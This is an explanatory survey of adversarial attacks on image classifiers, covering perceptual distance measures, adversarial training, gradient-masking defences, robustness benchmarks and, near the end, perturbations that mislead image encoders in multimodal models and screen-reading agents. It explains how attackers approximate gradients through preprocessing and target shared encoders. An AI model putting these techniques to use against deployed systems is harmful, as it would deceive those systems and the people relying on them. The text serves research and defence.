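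A change could be harder to see when it covered more of the picture. In the panda image, people noticed a change to a central square at an average of 6.5 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.9. Sen and colleagues suspected that the square's edges stood out against the black-and-white animal.

They also tested three alternatives to Lp norms: the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure; earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance; and the distance between two images in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. None gave a constant value for just-noticeable changes. The L3 norm varied least of all the measures, though still considerably. The comparison covered only three pictures and ten kinds of change.

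Participants could return to the original picture at any time. In practice, someone inspecting an image may have no original to compare it with, so larger changes could escape notice.

Images with different content can also have a high SSIM score. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors in a photograph, and the result scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original. Adding noise to the original, which left the person the same, gave a lower score of 0.87.

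### Measuring differences in colour

Equal steps in red, green and blue do not look equally large to people. The CIEDE2000 colour difference, which Shrestha and colleagues used to measure printing errors, is meant to correct for this. To compare two images, a program converts each pixel to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances roughly match perceived differences, then applies a formula to each pair of corresponding pixels and combines the results over the whole image.

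*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rough guide to the scale. People generally cannot see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Above 10, they see different colours.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that keeps this colour difference small instead of the L2 norm. The attack could make changes with a larger Lp norm without people noticing. These larger changes made classifiers more confident in the wrong label and made the images more likely to fool other classifiers too.

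The colour difference still compares pixels one at a time, so it can be large between a picture and a slightly shifted copy. It also doesn't account for each pixel's surroundings, although people notice speckles more easily in a clear sky than in fur. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) addresses the second problem by combining CIELAB distances with a separate method that leaves smooth regions mostly unchanged.

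CIEDE2000 is a reasonable measure of how visible a change is, but another limit is that it doesn't measure whether the picture still shows the same thing. Brightening a picture by 20 levels leaves its content the same, yet it gives a mid-grey pixel a CIEDE2000 difference of about 7, which people would see at a glance.

### Letting a neural network judge similarity

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to two images. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate it as follows:

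1. They give both images to a network, such as AlexNet, and record the outputs of its internal layers, called activations.
2. At each position in a layer, they scale the activations so that their L2 norm is 1.
3. They divide each layer's activations by √(width × height), which stops large layers from dominating.
4. They join all the layers into one long list for each image, φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the lists:

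d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The comparison uses both the colours of individual pixels and patterns the network has learned, such as edges and textures. To check it against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered image for two seconds and asked which was the original. If the change is invisible, people should be right half the time.

In one version of the study, with about 37,000 answers, the average LPIPS distance for each type and strength of attack had a correlation of 0.84 with how often people chose correctly. This correlation is strong, but because it is between averages, it could hide large errors on individual images.

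The researchers also used LPIPS for adversarial training, limiting the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images instead of the Lp distance. They tested the trained classifier on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks: L2, L∞, small spatial distortions, recolouring and changes to JPEG data. They counted an image as correctly classified only if the classifier withstood all five attacks on it.

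| Training method | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| L∞ adversarial training | 0.5% |
| L2 adversarial training | 12.3% |
| LPIPS adversarial training | 32.5% |

The LPIPS-trained classifier had not trained on any of the five, so this is good evidence that the wider measure helps with unfamiliar changes. But an attack designed around LPIPS reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier studied to 2.4%.

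LPIPS also makes the test depend on another neural network. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers want a measure of similarity to test how robust neural networks are, but that some of the best measures are themselves neural networks. An attacker could look for changes that people see easily but that LPIPS scores as small.

### Moving brightness and recolouring the picture

Wasserstein distance treats the brightness in an image as material that can move between pixels. Each move is measured by multiplying the amount of brightness by how far it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns one image into the other.

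Moving the only white pixel in a black greyscale image one place sideways switches two values between 0 and 1, so the L2 distance is √2. If the pixel moves 50 places instead, the L2 distance is still √2, but the Wasserstein distance rises from 1 to 50. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that for common real-world changes, Wasserstein distance grew roughly in line with the size of the change, while L2 distance did not.

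This measure handles brightening badly. It requires the two images to have the same total brightness, because otherwise there is material left over. If a researcher first rescales them to equal totals, a picture and a copy with every value doubled become identical.

A Wasserstein limit is also hard to enforce, whereas an attack can enforce an L∞ limit by clipping each pixel value to the permitted range. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) introduced an approximate method for bringing an image back within a Wasserstein limit. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that this method left images much closer to the originals than the limit required. This made the attack weaker than it could have been, which would make a classifier look safer than it was.

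Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, took a different approach and restricted the kind of change. An ordinary perturbation adds a separate amount to each pixel. A functional one applies the same function f to all of them:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Two pixels that start with the same colour therefore end with the same colour, which preserves outlines and shading. For example, f(x) = x + 20 brightens every pixel by 20 levels.

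Their attack, ReColorAdv, places a grid of points in colour space, chooses how far to move each one, and interpolates the new colours between them. A constraint limits how far any colour can move, and a penalty keeps similar colours moving together. The researchers got more natural-looking results in CIELUV, another colour space based on human vision, than in ordinary RGB, where one example had bright green blotches.

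ReColorAdv reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.0%. Combined with other attacks, it reduced an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 3.6%. Functional changes alone cannot shift or rotate an image, because the function applied to each pixel depends on the pixel's colour, not its position.

Laidlaw and Feizi suggested that large, uniform changes might also survive being photographed better than fine-grained ones. That fits the earlier evidence on blur and brightness, but the attacker would have to recolour the whole scene, perhaps with a filter over the lens.

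Researchers do not appear to have settled on one of these replacements, and some still used Lp norms years after the criticisms of 2018 and 2019. The AttackBench comparison of 2024 measured attacks by Lp norms, and the ballot study of 2025 set an L∞ limit on its printed changes.

### Which attackers need a small change

Even a perfect measure of how different two images look to people would matter for security only if attackers had to keep that difference small. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they must preserve, and looked for a realistic example of each type.

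| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect, even beside the original | None that they found compelling |
| Keep the content of a particular input | Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Produce an input that doesn't look suspicious | A banned visitor trying to pass face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Include a certain kind of content | A spammer delivering an advertisement |
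| Produce any input that works | A thief using a phone's face recognition to unlock it |

Most Lp tests resemble the first row. The attacker receives an image chosen at random and may change it only slightly. The other attackers have much more freedom. People watching an illegal stream will accept cropping or a border, and a spammer can design an image from scratch.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined the scenarios commonly used to justify studying small perturbations. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A driver avoiding traffic cameras can cover the number plate with simulated mud. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, since signs sometimes blow down.

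An attacker may not need to change the image. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary image and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. Many defences against small perturbations increase the number of errors on such images, which makes this attack more likely to work.

They demonstrated the problem on the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. They let an attacker freely change everything except the digit and a narrow margin around it. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and position, and needed a median of only six attempts to cause an error. An attacker would need a file or a printed page to carry out the background attack.

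Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less visible attack may go undiscovered for longer and may be easier to deny, which matters for a sticker meant to stay on a road sign for weeks. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of the paper's reasoning about ordinary errors. He argued that security depends partly on whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models. Gradient attacks often meet those conditions, but an ordinary error may not.

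Their failure to find an example in 2018 also doesn't prove that none exists. The ballot study offers a more plausible one, since a visible pattern on a ballot could alert voters or officials. But a voter has no clean copy of the ballot to compare it with, so the attacker may only need the page to look normal, which fits the third row of the table rather than the first.

### The case for keeping Lp norms

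Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended Lp limits as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would also help with harder problems. If the limit is small enough, a researcher can give the altered image the same label as the original without asking people to check, so a computer can run thousands of tests.

Two laboratories with the same pair of files and pixel scale will calculate the same L2 distance, while the LPIPS distance depends on which network they use. Lp limits also make proofs possible. For a linear classifier, researchers can calculate the exact size of the smallest change that alters the label, as in the earlier example. For some neural networks, they can prove that no change within a given limit will alter the label. A similar proof for LPIPS would also have to account for the network that measures the distance.

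Lp attacks are fairly good at finding changes that people miss. Laidlaw and colleagues found that L2 attacks were the most successful for a given level of visibility, apart from their own LPIPS attacks.

The objections to Lp norms mostly concern large limits and changes that the limits exclude. They matter much less when an attack succeeds with a change of one or two levels, as Carlini and Wagner's did on ImageNet. People still see the same picture, so the classifier's error shows that its decision depends on details that people ignore.

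Passing an L∞ test is less informative, because a classifier that passes can still fail against other kinds of small change. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against L∞ attacks, and it labelled 52.4% of images correctly when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Accuracy fell to 6.3% when attackers could instead shift parts of the picture slightly.

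## 2018–2026: Whole-image changes when the attacker supplies the file

Someone who uploads a picture to a website controls the whole image, so they can change the sky behind a stop sign as easily as the sign itself, in any colour the file format allows. The picture does not pass through a printer or a lens, and its distance, angle and lighting stay the same after the attacker chooses the perturbation. This removes most of the obstacles that Eykholt and colleagues listed for road signs. The attacker must still account for any changes the website makes to the file, and usually doesn't know the classifier's weights.

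### Between the upload and the classifier

Websites often shrink or crop an uploaded picture and compress it again as a JPEG. Shrinking one from 1,200 pixels wide to 224 merges about 29 pixels into each new one, which destroys fine patterns just as distance does. Earlier tests had shown that slight resizing and JPEG compression can each undo an adversarial example.

Unlike weather or a driver's route, however, this processing is usually the same every time, so an attacker who knows the steps can plan for them. Athalye and colleagues showed how to do this even when a step has no usable gradient. Let g stand for the processing, so that the classifier receives g(x). The attacker runs g as normal but calculates the gradient as if g had left the image alone:

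gradient of J(g(x), y) with respect to x ≈ gradient of J(z, y) with respect to z, at z = g(x)

This approximation works well for processing such as noise removal, which changes an image only slightly, and the small errors matter little over many steps. If the processing is random, the attacker can use expectation over transformation. Xu and colleagues used the same approximation on printed pages in 2024, with the printer and camera in place of g.

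The attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know the model's weights, because a perturbation transferred from another model usually has to be larger, and the website may limit queries. A computer can easily send the fewer than 1,000 queries that NIST cites, but a website that suspends accounts after a few rejected uploads may not allow that many.

Most tests of classifiers leave out all of these obstacles. The attacker has the model's weights, and the classifier receives the altered pixel values exactly as the attacker chose them. The results therefore measure how well a very well-informed attacker can do, and an outsider who can only upload images would probably do worse.

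### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried in 2014 with their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues later stated it as a min-max problem, with one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the average runs over the training images. The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the damaged images. In practice, the two alternate:

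1. The program takes a batch of training images and runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on each one, using the network's current weights.
2. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.
3. It moves on to the next batch and attacks again, because the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones for the new weights.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the finished network has no guarantee of robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step attack also makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as normal.

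### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, which is generally called gradient masking. Defensive distillation had worked in much the same way.

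The seven defences masked the gradient in several ways. Some included a step with no gradient. Others changed the image or the network at random, so a gradient calculated for one run was wrong for the next. Others passed the image through a network many times, which made the gradient vanish or grow out of control. Masking the gradient does not remove the adversarial examples, and an attacker with a better way of estimating the gradient can find them.

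Athalye and colleagues built such attacks and stayed within the perturbation limits that each defence's designers had said it could withstand. The attacks cut accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh kept 55%, on the easy MNIST digits. These figures are for the defences alone, although some designers had recommended adding adversarial training to theirs. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8 levels, and the new attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

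The paper also lists signs that a defence is masking its gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could simply replace the picture.

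Each of these points to a fault in the attack, so a low success rate reveals little about the classifier.

### A standard test

Until 2020, research teams usually chose the attacks for testing their own defences, and a poorly chosen attack made a defence look stronger than it was. AutoAttack, released that year, runs a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD with different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack uses no gradient, so it can expose a classifier that withstands the other attacks only because its gradient is hidden. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after all four attacks.

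RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published classifiers at fixed budgets. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 are near the bottom of its CIFAR-10 table. They label about 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, but their robust accuracies are below 2%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. For some classifiers, RobustBench lists a second, lower figure from a more suitable attack. One entry from 2021 dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers added examples transferred from the model it was based on. In 2024, MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training, scored 75.28%, the highest AutoAttack result in the table. A tailored attack lowered this to 73.10%, and MeanSparse now ranks second.

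### Robust accuracy today

The table compares the most robust listed models with two earlier ones. CIFAR-100 contains small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but with 100 labels.

| Dataset and model | L∞ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8 levels | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8 levels | 87.14% | 44.04% |
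| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 8 levels | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse, 2024 | 8 levels | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, MeanSparse, 2024 | 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures are standard AutoAttack scores. Tailored attacks lowered MeanSparse's CIFAR-10 score by two to three points, so the other two datasets' figures may also be slightly high.

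The best CIFAR-10 model labels 9,368 of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly, but an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels can make it mislabel 1,997 of those, or about 21%. On ImageNet, an attacker limited to changes of up to 4 levels also makes the model mislabel about 21% of the images it would otherwise get right.

Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the most recent model in RobustBench dates from 2024. Two teams have reported higher ImageNet scores than any model he counted. Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% at the same budget of 4 levels in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), and Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.54% under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025).

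Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with standard models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, where he could match every design exactly, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, the average gap was 7.6 points, but he had to compare more than half of those robust models with a related design.

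He also compared them with the most accurate classifiers of any kind, which makes the loss of accuracy look larger. The best ImageNet classifier he lists scores 91.0%, 12.2 points above the most robust one. Part of that gap comes from better designs and more training, so the matched comparison is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy. For a website that checks millions of harmless uploads, even a few points of accuracy may be a lot to give up for protection against a rare attacker.

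### What more data and computing power can buy

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* how much longer extra computing power could sustain this rise. They found that it improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best published results exactly.

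Bartoldson and colleagues estimated where the improvement would end. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures. They then fitted a formula to the results, which for perfectly realistic pictures is

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training images. Less realistic pictures make E larger.

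The formula helped them choose a better balance between network size and data. One of their models beat the previous record by about one point with less than a third as many weights. A much larger training run produced the 73.71% in the table.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is roughly a billion times as much computing as their best model, which took a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and it assumes that training methods stay the same.

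To find out why the curve might stop short of 100%, three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. The people got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would have labelled every other image correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the object named by the label. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

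Sharif and colleagues had misled people with changes of about 25 levels, but here a limit of 8 levels was sometimes enough. The pictures are tiny, and the attacked network was robust. Attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that also mislead people. Only three people, all from the research team, judged the images, so the exact share of invalid images is uncertain. Still, part of the gap between 74% and 100% seems to come from the test, because an attacker with this budget can sometimes actually change what the picture shows.

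The leaderboard may also overstate progress on new pictures. The top ten CIFAR-10 entries all rely on computer-generated training pictures. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that some of these pictures closely resemble the test images, and that the test images with the closest matches benefit most. Training on only the most similar 1% of the generated pictures could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

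Scaling has improved robustness more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights, compared with at most about 200 million in earlier robust models, on more than a billion web pictures. To reduce computation, they started with small pictures and a one-step attack, then trained briefly on full-size pictures with stronger attacks. The network's robust accuracy of 71.0% was 11.4 points above the previous record. It also resisted L1 and L2 attacks much better than earlier networks trained against L∞ attacks, though it too had not trained on L1 or L2 attacks. The slow progress predicted for CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't necessarily apply to larger pictures, at least while robust models remain small by current standards.

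### Chatbots and agents that read the screen

Most web pictures have a caption rather than a label from a fixed list, so Wang and colleagues trained their network to match altered pictures with the right captions. This kind of network is called an image encoder, and it turns a picture into a list of numbers that another program can compare with text. Multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, commonly use an encoder to pass pictures to a language model.

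A perturbation that misleads the encoder can therefore mislead everything that depends on it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, points to CLIP and SigLIP, two encoders that many systems share. It lists AnyAttack, a 2025 attack that alters image files to mislead CLIP's encoder, and classes it as white-box. If a company keeps its language model secret but uses a public encoder, an attacker still has the weights for the part that processes the image.

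The survey's table of attacks lists targets and datasets but no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the attacks work against a finished product. Bartoldson and colleagues tested one closed model, GPT-4, which labelled 44% of the 2,629 altered images correctly, compared with about 64% for the human participants.

This is weak evidence of transfer. The researchers selected images that fooled their own network, and many of these no longer showed a clear object. Only the people later labeled the unaltered versions, and GPT-4 might have struggled with such tiny pictures even unaltered. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is of little use for judging the multimodal models of 2026.

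Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. A picture on a web page reaches such an agent without passing through a camera, but the attacker doesn't control the rest of the screen. If the picture fills a fifth of the screenshot, the attacker needs changes five times as large, by the same rough calculation as for road signs. The browser may resize the picture to fit the window, and the agent's software may then shrink the screenshot.

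An attack on a screen-reading agent therefore has some of the same difficulties as an attack on a road sign, but they are milder because a page's layout is much more predictable than a street and there is no glare or printing error. Neither the survey's table nor the GPT-4 test includes a screen-reading agent, so neither can confirm this comparison.

Processing the picture before classifying it is unlikely to be a sufficient defence for either kind of system. One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke cleaned up each ImageNet picture first, and its accuracy fell to 0% once the attack accounted for the cleaning. Such an attack would be harder for someone who doesn't know what processing a company uses.

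### Laboratory attacks and real ones

Much of the research involves altered files, even for systems that use cameras. Of the 29 attacks on visual systems in Li and colleagues' table, 15 are digital and 14 physical, and 20 assume access to the model's weights. One digital attack from 2024 intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it, which avoids the problems of light and distance. The researchers tested it on a standard set of photographs and in a driving simulator. To use it on a real vehicle, an attacker would first have to break into the vehicle's electronics, and might then have simpler ways to cause harm.

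The studies in this section are all research demonstrations, and none documents a real attacker using a faint whole-image perturbation to fool a system in public use. People have reasons to try, such as getting a film past a copyright filter, but they often have cruder options, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out. The filter's operator would struggle to recognise a faint perturbation afterwards, because the picture looks normal and the error looks like an ordinary mistake. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has done it.
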